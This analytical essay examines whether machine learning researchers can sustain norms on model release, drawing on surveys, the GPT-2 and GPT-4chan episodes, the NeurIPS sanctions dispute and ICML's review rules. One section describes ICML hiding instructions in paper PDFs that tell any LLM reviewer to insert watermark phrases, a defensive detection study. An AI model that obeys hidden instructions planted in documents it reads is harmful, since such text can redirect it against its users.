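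The companies seem to want their rivals to hold back too. Sam Altman publicly promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment research warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. People who would slow down if others did would probably call for common limits. But they could do so without expecting rivals to comply, and some employees told Mills they feared their own executives would put profit first.

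The decisions of 2026 are stronger evidence than anything from 2019 of how much companies will give up by holding back a release. Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for about two months, and OpenAI dropped a release it had scheduled. But each company followed its own judgement or policy, and neither appears to have acted because the other expected it to. AI21 gave up less when it deferred to OpenAI in 2019, but its decision is better evidence of a shared norm, because it held back out of respect for colleagues whose fears it thought exaggerated.

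Companies have faced almost no penalties for their release decisions. Those that publish weights have kept their place in the field. Meta's vice-president for AI research, for example, was vice-chair of the Partnership's board when the Partnership released its 2023 guidance. Critics of Mythos mostly accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and the company changed course only when they accused it of hiding something from users.

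The norm also does not reach everyone who could break it. Open-weight developers follow the field's older expectation of openness and have no agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if every leading company held back a dangerous model, the delay would last only until an open developer caught up. If open developers are some months behind, that could be about as long as the 189 days when the largest GPT-2 had no public equivalent.

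## Where researchers agree and where they divide

A few companies made the release decisions of 2026, and most of the people who commented on them publicly were prominent writers, so surveys are a better guide to what ordinary researchers think. A norm can form only if researchers agree on which acts it requires or forbids. For a rule against releasing dangerous models, though, agreement among the few groups able to train them matters most.

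### Support for review before publication

The most useful survey on publication norms was conducted in September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, of whom 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

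Most respondents (59%) agreed that research institutions, including companies and universities, should practise "pre-publication review", but only 20% agreed strongly. The questionnaire defined this as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

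This is less than a mandate for restraint, since an institution could discuss every paper seriously and still publish all of them. The majority is also uncertain. If fewer than about 48% of the people who didn't reply would have agreed, most of the 3,030 were not in favour. Those who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who didn't, and their work had been cited less.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent saw three of seven items, so each item had roughly 220 answers. Of those asked, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents therefore didn't recognise an absolute duty to release a model like GPT-2, though some may have chosen the next option on the scale, that withholding one needed a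 very strong reason.

Respondents most trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, which scored above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Facebook scored lowest of the American technology companies. Most of the bodies whose norms researchers would most readily accept had little control over what anyone published.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

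Bicchieri's definition of a norm depends on people's beliefs about each other, which most surveys leave out. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured these beliefs in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of natural language processing researchers. In May and June 2022, they asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree.

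"What Do NLP Researchers Believe?" reports survey results from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers with the Association for Computational Linguistics, about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the association's members, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

One statement concerned the existing limits on posting preprints at the association's conferences, which were meant to keep authors anonymous during review and were stricter than those at NeurIPS. Under these limits, authors lost the early public date that a preprint gives their work. Even so, 63% of respondents agreed that anonymity was valuable enough to justify restrictions. Respondents expected only about 51% of their colleagues to agree. Michael and colleagues suggest that people gave too much weight to the policy's opponents, who had argued against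 it on Twitter.

Respondents misjudged the field most on the question of scale. They guessed that 47% of the field believed existing methods, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but the real figure was 17%.

These results make it risky to infer researchers' opinions from the argument over GPT-2. Researchers who followed it online may have concluded that hardly anyone supported restraint, and anyone willing to hold back only if others did would then have had no reason to. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked researchers in 2019 what they thought their colleagues believed about GPT-2. But researchers did accept the anonymity policy, which put a limit on publishing their own papers.

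### Approval and the willingness to pay for it

More often, support weakens when a rule applies to the people who approved of it. In one survey, 59% of respondents backed review before publication. A few months later, NeurIPS asked authors for much less, a paragraph on social impact, and a slight majority in the small survey of authors disliked how it had framed the requirement. The two surveys had different respondents, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

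Zhang and colleagues describe the review as being for "work that has some chance of adverse impact", so a researcher can sincerely want institutions to examine dangerous work and also believe that their own paper on faster training is harmless. If most authors think this way, a norm can have majority support even though few people believe it applies to them.

The survey also found that 58% of researchers strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. These were only stated intentions, but researchers had acted on similar views the year before. About 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It helped that the employees were objecting to one identifiable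 project and could address the managers who controlled it.

By 2026 the debate had moved from how AI research should be published to how fast it should proceed. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Researchers have probably become more cautious, but it is unclear by how much, because someone can oppose developing AI as fast as possible without wanting to slow it down. The majority in the later survey also includes both people who would slow development and people who would stop it, and they would have to settle that difference before they could agree on a rule.

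In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", meaning that each signatory could now see how many others shared the concern.

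Signing the letter required little commitment. Fortune (2026) called it careful and slightly vague, and people could sign whether they wanted a slowdown now or only the option of one later. In May, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* had proposed a more demanding test, in which researchers would pledge to make a personal sacrifice to slow work on AI capabilities. The pledge would bind them only once it was triggered, and a separate survey would first establish the circumstances in which they would be concerned enough to act. Such a pledge suits conditional followers, and the number of people willing to sign it would be better evidence of a norm than any of the percentages above.

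### University and company researchers

Researchers in universities and companies disagree about how much influence private firms should have over the field. In the 2022 survey, 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry said that firms had too much. Since 58% is still a majority, many company researchers evidently had doubts about their own employers' role. The two groups also differed over training data. According to Tech Brew, 25% of researchers in industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data. Academics' views were closer to those of the British public, and academics were even more likely than the public to insist that companies get explicit permission from whoever created the data.

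On sharing research, however, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. That fits what happened in 2019, when universities and companies were each divided over publishing models like GPT-2. But the survey came before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, so the result may not hold for companies that now earn money by keeping their weights private.

The distrust still matters for publication norms, because a company that wants other researchers to accept less access is asking people who already think it has too much influence. Anima Anandkumar's complaint about access to GPT-2 would have found sympathy in universities, even among people who thought the model was dangerous.

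### Present harms and future capabilities

Researchers are also divided between those concerned with harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance, and those concerned with what more capable systems might do. Karanam, writing for a University College London (UCL) team that surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most are not chiefly worried about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that this was the main worry for 3%, a much narrower finding than its title suggests.

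Other surveys seem to contradict this one, but they asked different things:

| What researchers were asked | Result | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Their main worry about AI | 3% named existential risk | Intelligibberish, on the UCL survey |
| Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed | Michael and colleagues |
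| Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed | Intelligibberish, on a survey by Field |

One person could give the answer in the third row, and perhaps the second, but not the first. Few people rank a remote catastrophe as their main worry, but many think somebody should work on it. Field's survey had a response rate of only about 10%, and just 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power. Many of those who agreed that researchers should be concerned had therefore not heard of one of the main arguments for concern.

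Some researchers object to the survey questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, who had started the boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take a survey on the future of AI, but he declined after reading it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. If others declined for the same reason, such surveys leave out some sceptics.

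A researcher worried about what people could do with a powerful model has a reason to keep its weights private, while one worried about bias in existing models has a reason to want outsiders to examine them. This helps explain why researchers could agree in 2019 that language models carried risks and still disagree about whether releasing one would help or do harm.

The groups overlap, however. In the 2022 survey, women and people from underrepresented minorities were more likely than other respondents to think an AI catastrophe plausible (46% and 53% respectively). Michael and colleagues suggest that this pessimism may come from the disproportionate harm that technology already does to these groups. The boundary has also moved as systems have improved. The idea of AI systems designing better AI systems was speculative when Dietterich objected to it, but it is now part of companies' plans.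 In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) calls the idea abstract and futuristic "until recently" and notes that many people involved in pursuing it now express concern.

### National communities

The surveys are weakest on China, whose companies release the strongest open-weight models. Very few of Zhang and colleagues' respondents did research there, and only 3% of the 2022 respondents were in China, compared with 9% of the association's members. The agreement the surveys show is mainly among researchers in North America and Europe.

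The little evidence on national differences concerns trust. Respondents with a first degree from China trusted Chinese technology companies more than those who had studied in the United States did. They also trusted Western companies more, so national loyalty alone does not explain the difference. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a joint survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks of AI and how to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but suggests that the survey might also reveal unexpected common ground.

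Proposals to slow development have already run into this division. *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort but addressed its request to the American government. By September 2026, the heads of several American companies were calling for a slowdown, and China was describing the campaign as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Chinese researchers might share the signatories' worries and still suspect that a slower pace would preserve an American lead.

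### The letter against GPT-4chan

In June 2022, many researchers united against Yannic Kilcher's release of a language model. Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had further trained an openly available model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a website notorious for racist abuse. He used bots running the model to post thousands of messages on the board without telling its users, and he put the weights on Hugging Face, which soon blocked access to them.

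Percy Liang and Rob Reich, both Stanford professors, organised an open letter condemning the deployment, and several hundred people signed it. Only weeks earlier, Liang and his colleagues had written that the field lacked norms on release. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but objected to deploying the model on people who didn't know they were reading a machine's output. Kilcher thought the bots had done little harm, given what people already posted on 4chan.

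By Merton's test, the indignation is evidence that Kilcher had violated a real obligation. The letter is also one of the few cases in which researchers publicly penalized someone for how they had released a model. But Kilcher had also broken an older and more widely shared rule against experimenting on people without their consent, and people who disagreed about staged release could sign for that reason alone. Signing also carried no risk for them, and Kilcher was an individual with no large laboratory behind him. The letter is good evidence that researchers agree on an extreme case, but it only weakly suggests that they would censure a major company for an ordinary release.

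### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

The fastest collective action came in March 2026, over who could publish at NeurIPS. On 23 March, the conference released a handbook stating that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to representatives of institutions under American sanctions. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. The rule appeared to shut out Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime.

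Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged researchers in China not to submit papers to the conference or review for it unless the rule changed. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that two researchers at Tencent turned down senior roles at the conference. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that on 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. The next day CAST announced that it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and would support other conferences instead.

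NeurIPS withdrew the rule four days after publishing it. Baptista reports for Reuters that the organisers apologised and blamed a miscommunication with their legal team. They said they had meant to exclude only those on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which the United States often uses against militants and drug traffickers, and which NeurIPS had applied before.

If this explanation is right, the boycott got NeurIPS to correct a mistake sooner, rather than making it give up a policy it wanted. People took sides while some of the confusion was still unresolved. Tang describes the new rule as applying to the Specially Designated Nationals list, but according to Baptista that was the narrower, existing restriction. The protesters got the old rule back, but NeurIPS still has to comply with American sanctions, and some researchers continued to argue that its foundation should move to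 another country.

Individuals outside China also objected to restricting access to the conference, but the organised pressure came from Chinese bodies. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference, although she belonged to no listed institution and was not a citizen of a sanctioned country. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the rule as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

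Those bodies had leverage that the Partnership on AI never had. By 2025, China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. CAST could also affect careers. After NeurIPS apologised, CAST still said it would not count papers accepted in 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists.

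This penalty changed researchers' behavior, or at least their plans. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers, fearing that others would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different priorities. Giving up a NeurIPS paper is a much greater sacrifice than writing an impact statement. But when researchers do so out of fear, their compliance with a national body's demand doesn't show that they accept it.

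The dispute shows that large parts of the field can act together within days when an established body leads and controls something its members need. The Chinese bodies defended access to publication, a familiar principle that served their members' interests. A norm of withholding dangerous models would require the same researchers to give up access or credit, and would need support from rival countries at the same time.

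The dispute also made such support harder to organise. CAST called for open international cooperation while redirecting money away from the field's main international meeting. In April, The Wire China reported that CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive. If they draw researchers away from NeurIPS, its checklist and code of ethics will reach fewer of the people who build the leading open-weight models.

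## Whether the reactions show a lack of cohesion

The dispute over American sanctions showed that machine learning researchers can act together within days, at least when national bodies lead them. The argument that they still lack the cohesion for binding norms is based on their reactions to three reasonable proposals, which they resisted or complied with only on paper. This description of their reactions is mostly accurate. Researchers divided over GPT-2, most impact statements were thin, and there is little sign that anyone acted on the Partnership on AI's advice. It is less certain that the proposals were a fair test, or that a cohesive field would have accepted them. If such a field would have reacted the same way, the reactions are poor evidence of low cohesion.

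### Whether the danger justified restraint

A cohesive field could reasonably refuse to hold back a harmless model. If researchers resisted mainly because they thought the danger was small, resistance should fall as the danger becomes clearer. That is roughly what happened between GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI never found strong evidence that people were misusing models like GPT-2. Mythos, however, had already found thousands of serious software flaws when Anthropic restricted it, and more commentators sympathized with the restriction. The comparison is imperfect because computer security already had a norm of careful disclosure.

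Doubts about the danger explain much less of the reaction to the impact statement. Theorists who foresaw no consequences could say so using the sentence NeurIPS supplied, so they had little reason to object on this ground. These doubts also don't explain why AI21 and the Grover team held models back in 2019, since both thought OpenAI had overestimated the risk.

Low cohesion would be the better explanation if researchers agreed that a model was dangerous and a group published it anyway without losing standing. GPT-2 can't test this because researchers never agreed that it was dangerous. GPT-4chan comes closer. Several hundred people condemned its deployment, but they objected partly because Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent. A clearer test would be how researchers treat a developer that publishes the weights of a model as good at attacking software as Mythos.

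### Whether the critics were enforcing openness

Alternatively, the field may have been cohesive all along in its support for openness. On this view, OpenAI broke a norm by withholding GPT-2, and the criticism was the penalty for doing so.

Shevlane explains why researchers might see it that way. Code is to them what a lab notebook is to a biologist, and the best description of a trained model is the model itself. If a laboratory announces a result but withholds the model, its colleagues must therefore take on trust something they would normally check. Shevlane writes that AI systems leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people at first treat them as scientific findings rather than hazardous machines.

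Much of the record shows people noticing departures from openness and objecting in public, which is one thing a cohesive field does. Critics of OpenAI complained that they could not check or study the model. By Connor Leahy's account, people who withheld work were ridiculed. But the Brown students and Salesforce published without any visible penalty. When Anthropic secretly made a model worse at some machine learning research in June 2026, researchers protested and the company quickly stopped hiding it.

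But the objections did not continue, as they would have in a field firmly united behind openness. NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award in 2020 while OpenAI was withholding the model's weights, and the leading American companies have since kept their strongest models private with almost no loss of standing. Researchers also supported openness less strongly than the protests suggested. Only 22% of researchers surveyed in 2019 said that they must always share a trained model, and in 2022 a majority of language researchers accepted limits on posting their own preprints.

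The critics did not agree on a rule either, and proposed different alternatives. They agreed more in disliking how OpenAI had behaved than on what a laboratory may withhold.

The openness norm therefore accounts for a good deal of the hostility in 2019, but it does not show that the field is cohesive. Researchers have not held the large companies to either openness about models or restraint. This is some of the best evidence that the field lacks cohesion, but it may also reflect how little leverage researchers have, since a company that sells access to a model does not need their approval.

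### Who decided and what power they had

OpenAI made its decision alone and told journalists before other researchers. If that was the main problem, a similar rule should do better when researchers have helped write it. The Partnership on AI's white paper is a partial counterexample. The organization held workshops and consulted many people, yet the paper seems to have had very little effect.

The Partnership had a good process but no means of enforcement. In 2020, NeurIPS could enforce its requirement for impact statements because it controlled which papers were accepted, but it held most of the debate about the requirement after deciding to impose it. OpenAI had neither a good process nor any power over other groups. Since none of the three initiatives combined rules that researchers had helped to shape with a body able to enforce them, their failure is weak evidence about whether that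 combination would work.

The NeurIPS code of ethics came closer to testing whether researchers would obey a firm rule on release, since the organisers circulated a draft before adopting it and can reject papers that violate it. But its provision on high-risk models is too vague to count as a firm rule.

Enforcement was also weak because peer review is a poor way to judge distant consequences, for the reasons Shevlane gives. Shevlane concludes that reformers met resistance from the institutions they wanted to change as well as from researchers. If the weakness of peer review was the main problem, compliance should depend on how much the organisers demand and be strongest where reviewers can check it. That matches the history of NeurIPS. Far fewer papers discussed social impact once the separate section became optional, and the conference's clearest requirements concern matters such as withdrawn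 datasets and payment for participants.

This explanation fits the response to GPT-2 in 2019 less well, because some researchers exercised restraint without being forced to. OpenAI could not penalise anyone for publishing a similar model, but five of the eight groups that had one kept their largest versions private until OpenAI released GPT-2 in full.

Machine learning has several large conferences that write and apply rules. This weakens the argument that the field lacks cohesion because a cohesive field would have created a body with enough authority. But it leaves unexplained why the conferences have used their authority so sparingly on the release of models.

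### Cheap replication and slow norms

A training run for GPT-2 cost about $50,000, so too many groups could afford one for any norm to restrain them all. If cost was the deciding factor, an expensive model should stay unavailable longer than a cheap one, whatever researchers think of withholding it. GPT-3 fits this prediction. Replication is irrelevant to the impact statement, though, because an author who neglected theirs didn't undo anyone else's work.

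Cheap replication explains why someone published a model like GPT-2, but not why nobody seems to have treated them worse afterwards. Even a very cohesive field might have been unable to stop two students with free computing power, but it could still have penalised them once they had published. Either the field was incapable of responding to a breach, or most researchers did not think the students had committed one. The evidence from 2019 favours the second explanation, since many people thought OpenAI was in the wrong.

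The 2019–2021 period may also have been too short to judge the field's cohesion. Sonnenburg and colleagues complained in 2007 that machine learning researchers were not sharing their code. Sharing it took about twelve years to become a habit, even though authors who share code can gain users and citations. At that pace, a norm proposed with the GPT-2 announcement in 2019 would become a habit in about 2031. A norm of restraint would probably take longer, because researchers who follow it give up credit.

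If slowness could always excuse a lack of shared norms, no amount of failure would ever count against the field. If norms were merely slow to form, people should already be moving towards one practice. Conferences have moved this way on ethics in papers. NeurIPS has kept its checklist, added a code and recruited far more ethics reviewers, and other conferences have adopted rules of their own. There has been no similar movement on the release of models. The leading American companies keep their best models private while Chinese companies and others publish strong ones, and after seven years there is still no common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

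### Rules on reviewing that conferences enforce

Machine learning researchers can sustain at least some binding norms, since they enforce rules on how they review each other's papers. In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because people reviewing for the conference had broken such a rule.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should use large language models (LLMs), so the organisers created two policies based on their feedback. One banned LLMs entirely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned the ban only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

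The organisers then caught offenders with a hidden watermark:

1. They compiled 170,000 phrases and randomly picked two for each submitted paper.
2. They put an instruction in the paper's PDF that a human reader would not see, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review.
3. They flagged reviews that showed signs of the watermark. A person checked every case, in case the reviewer had only been pointing out the hidden text.
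4. They removed the offending reviews. If the offender was the person assigned to review on behalf of a submission (a "reciprocal reviewer"), they rejected that submission too.

The organisers found 795 offending reviews by 506 people. This was about 1% of all reviews, but the rate was higher among reviewers under the strict policy, who were the only ones who could break it. The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, and the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000. They missed an unknown number of offending reviews, because anyone who knew about the watermark could easily get around it.

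The penalty was severe, since the offender's co-authors also had their paper rejected. In a later update, Agarwal and colleagues thanked offenders who had written to accept responsibility. Those letters suggest that some people thought the rule was legitimate even after losing a paper to it, though anyone who resented the rule had less reason to write.

A penalty this large can deter people even if the organisers catch few of them. Suppose pasting a paper into a chatbot saves a reviewer five hours, and the reviewer's own submission took 500. Cheating then loses more time than it saves, on average, if the organisers catch more than one cheat in a hundred. A group deciding whether to publish its own version of GPT-2 faced no comparable loss.

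ICML had announced the penalty in advance in its *LLM Policy*, which warned reviewers that breaking their assigned policy could get their own papers rejected. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors who neglect their reviewing duties can have every submission that lists them as an author rejected, regardless of merit. ICLR also announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it.

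NeurIPS has a similarly firm rule against collusion, in which authors secretly arrange favourable reviews. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and a few have bid deceptively. NeurIPS says it will immediately remove colluders from the reviewing system, reject all the papers involved, and notify the colluders' institutions and other conferences. NeurIPS doesn't say in its handbook how often it has punished collusion, so ICML's rejections are much better evidence of enforcement.

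### The limit on preprints

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few who went far above it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests.

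Avasthi (2026) adds that submitters may have only three papers under consideration at a time, and that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit of two. She objects that how much science enters the record now depends on the capacity of volunteers rather than on how much science people are doing. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by having different co-authors submit their papers.

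The arXiv submission cap is weaker evidence of cohesion than ICML's rejections. The site can count a person's submissions and refuse the third, so the cap works even if researchers don't accept it or expect anything of each other. It also applies to every subject on arXiv, not just machine learning. Rules that require judgment are harder for the site to enforce. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a commentator who doubted that staff could deal with falsified, plagiarised and nonsensical papers on such a scale.

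### Why restraint is harder to enforce

ICML and arXiv could act because they could tell when someone had broken the rule. The publication of a model is usually even easier to detect, because its makers advertise it, but people disagree about whether publishing it was wrong. Better detection could not have settled whether a text generator with 1.5 billion weights was too dangerous to publish, and two NeurIPS committees disagreed about which papers to flag for ethical concerns.

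ICML also controls something that offenders need. If it rejects their paper, they have to wait for another conference, whereas a group that wants to publish a model can put it on any website. Hosts do have some power, as Hugging Face showed when it blocked GPT-4chan. But Kilcher could have moved the files elsewhere, and a host whose business is sharing models has little reason to block them often.

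The rules on reviewing also protect the people who have to follow them. A careless review harms an author, and most reviewers are also authors, so they benefit when the conference catches other people cheating. The harm from a text generator falls mainly on people outside the field, such as readers of fake news, while the researchers who publish it get the credit. This difference may explain why researchers reacted so quickly to Anthropic's hidden safeguard and to the NeurIPS rule on sanctioned institutions, both of which harmed researchers directly.

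Consent may matter too. ICML penalised people for breaking an explicit promise. Of the people who trained models like GPT-2, only the outside researchers with access to OpenAI's own versions had promised OpenAI anything.

These differences make it hard to attribute the weakness of release norms to the character of the field. The same researchers face strict rules when a breach is easy to identify and a conference can punish it. However, ICML's success is partly evidence of good organisation. A written rule is not yet a norm in Bicchieri's sense, and nobody has measured whether reviewers would obey this one if the organisers stopped checking. Machine learning can enforce some shared rules, but it may still lack the mutual expectations that restraint would need, because restraint has no such organisers to enforce it.

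### How cryptographers handled results found by AI

Cryptographers faced a related problem in November 2026, after an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude found a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that people are adopting because future quantum computers should be unable to break them. Two American government standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on these methods.

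The Cryptography Incident Review Group reviewed Anthropic's results before publication. According to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic shared the results with several of its members on 16 November. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, confirms that the group saw them in advance. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the American government also received drafts on 16 November. Anthropic published its four papers on 30 November, and the group released its assessment the same day.

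The group found that the attack was not a practical threat. At the sizes people use, it is far slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Even against the weakest versions, it needs far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 operations. Its importance is theoretical. If engineers enlarged the standards in a certain way, the standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

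The process was partly improvised. Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) appeared on 29 November, so Anthropic had consulted individual experts before the 21-member group was publicly known. Confidentiality was also imperfect. Martin describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older and very widely used encryption method. Still, a group of recognised experts had assessed the work by the time everyone could read it. The researchers who evaluated GPT-2 during its staged release had no such collective role.

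Because the attack was harmless in practice, publishing it did not test anyone's restraint. A harder case became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They urged everyone to move faster to the newer standards, which don't share these weaknesses, and expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

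Within a week, Anthropic published an attack that threatened nobody, and both Anthropic and a rival declined to publish more dangerous ones. This is how a disclosure norm should work, and both companies gave up some scientific credit to follow it. Both employ machine learning researchers, so people in that profession can exercise restraint.

Restraint is easier in cryptography. Researchers expect each other to attack encryption methods, since people trust a method only after many attempts to break it have failed. They also expect a warning before the details of a serious weakness are published. The delay gives the people who run vulnerable systems time to replace the encryption, and it can end once they have. OpenAI had no similar way to fix people's tendency to believe fake news.

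The comparison therefore only modestly supports the idea that a cohesive field adopts reasonable norms. Anthropic and OpenAI made the decision about the more serious weaknesses themselves and mention consulting only the government, so it is unclear whether cryptographers as a profession had any say. The delay also depends on other groups. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", and two companies had already found such weaknesses separately. The cryptographers did not ask for general secrecy either, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent.

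### The initiatives and the five features of a binding norm

The table compares the three initiatives with ICML's ban on LLM use by reviewers who had agreed to it. Staged release led to more voluntary sacrifice than the others, but no penalties. ICML imposed by far the heaviest penalties, but for breaching a much smaller and better-defined duty.

| Feature | Staged release of GPT-2 | NeurIPS 2020 impact statement | Partnership on AI's white paper | ICML 2026 reviewing rule |
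|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed content | No: people called both withholding and publishing responsible | Authors knew they had to write something, but not what was adequate | Broad recommendations, with no consensus behind them | Yes: no LLM use at all |
| Mutual expectation | Some, as with AI21 and the Grover team | Weak: most authors surveyed thought reviewers ignored the statements | No clear sign | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
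| Compliance when it is costly | Some, though often for commercial reasons or as a courtesy | Little: most authors surveyed spent under two hours | No known case | Some: reviewers gave up a tool that saves time |
| Penalties for breach | None visible for groups that published | None for a poor statement alone; four papers rejected in ethics review | None | 497 papers rejected |
| Reach | Too narrow: one public equivalent was enough to end the delay | Every published paper | Only those who chose to follow it | Every reviewer under the strict policy, though many could evade detection |
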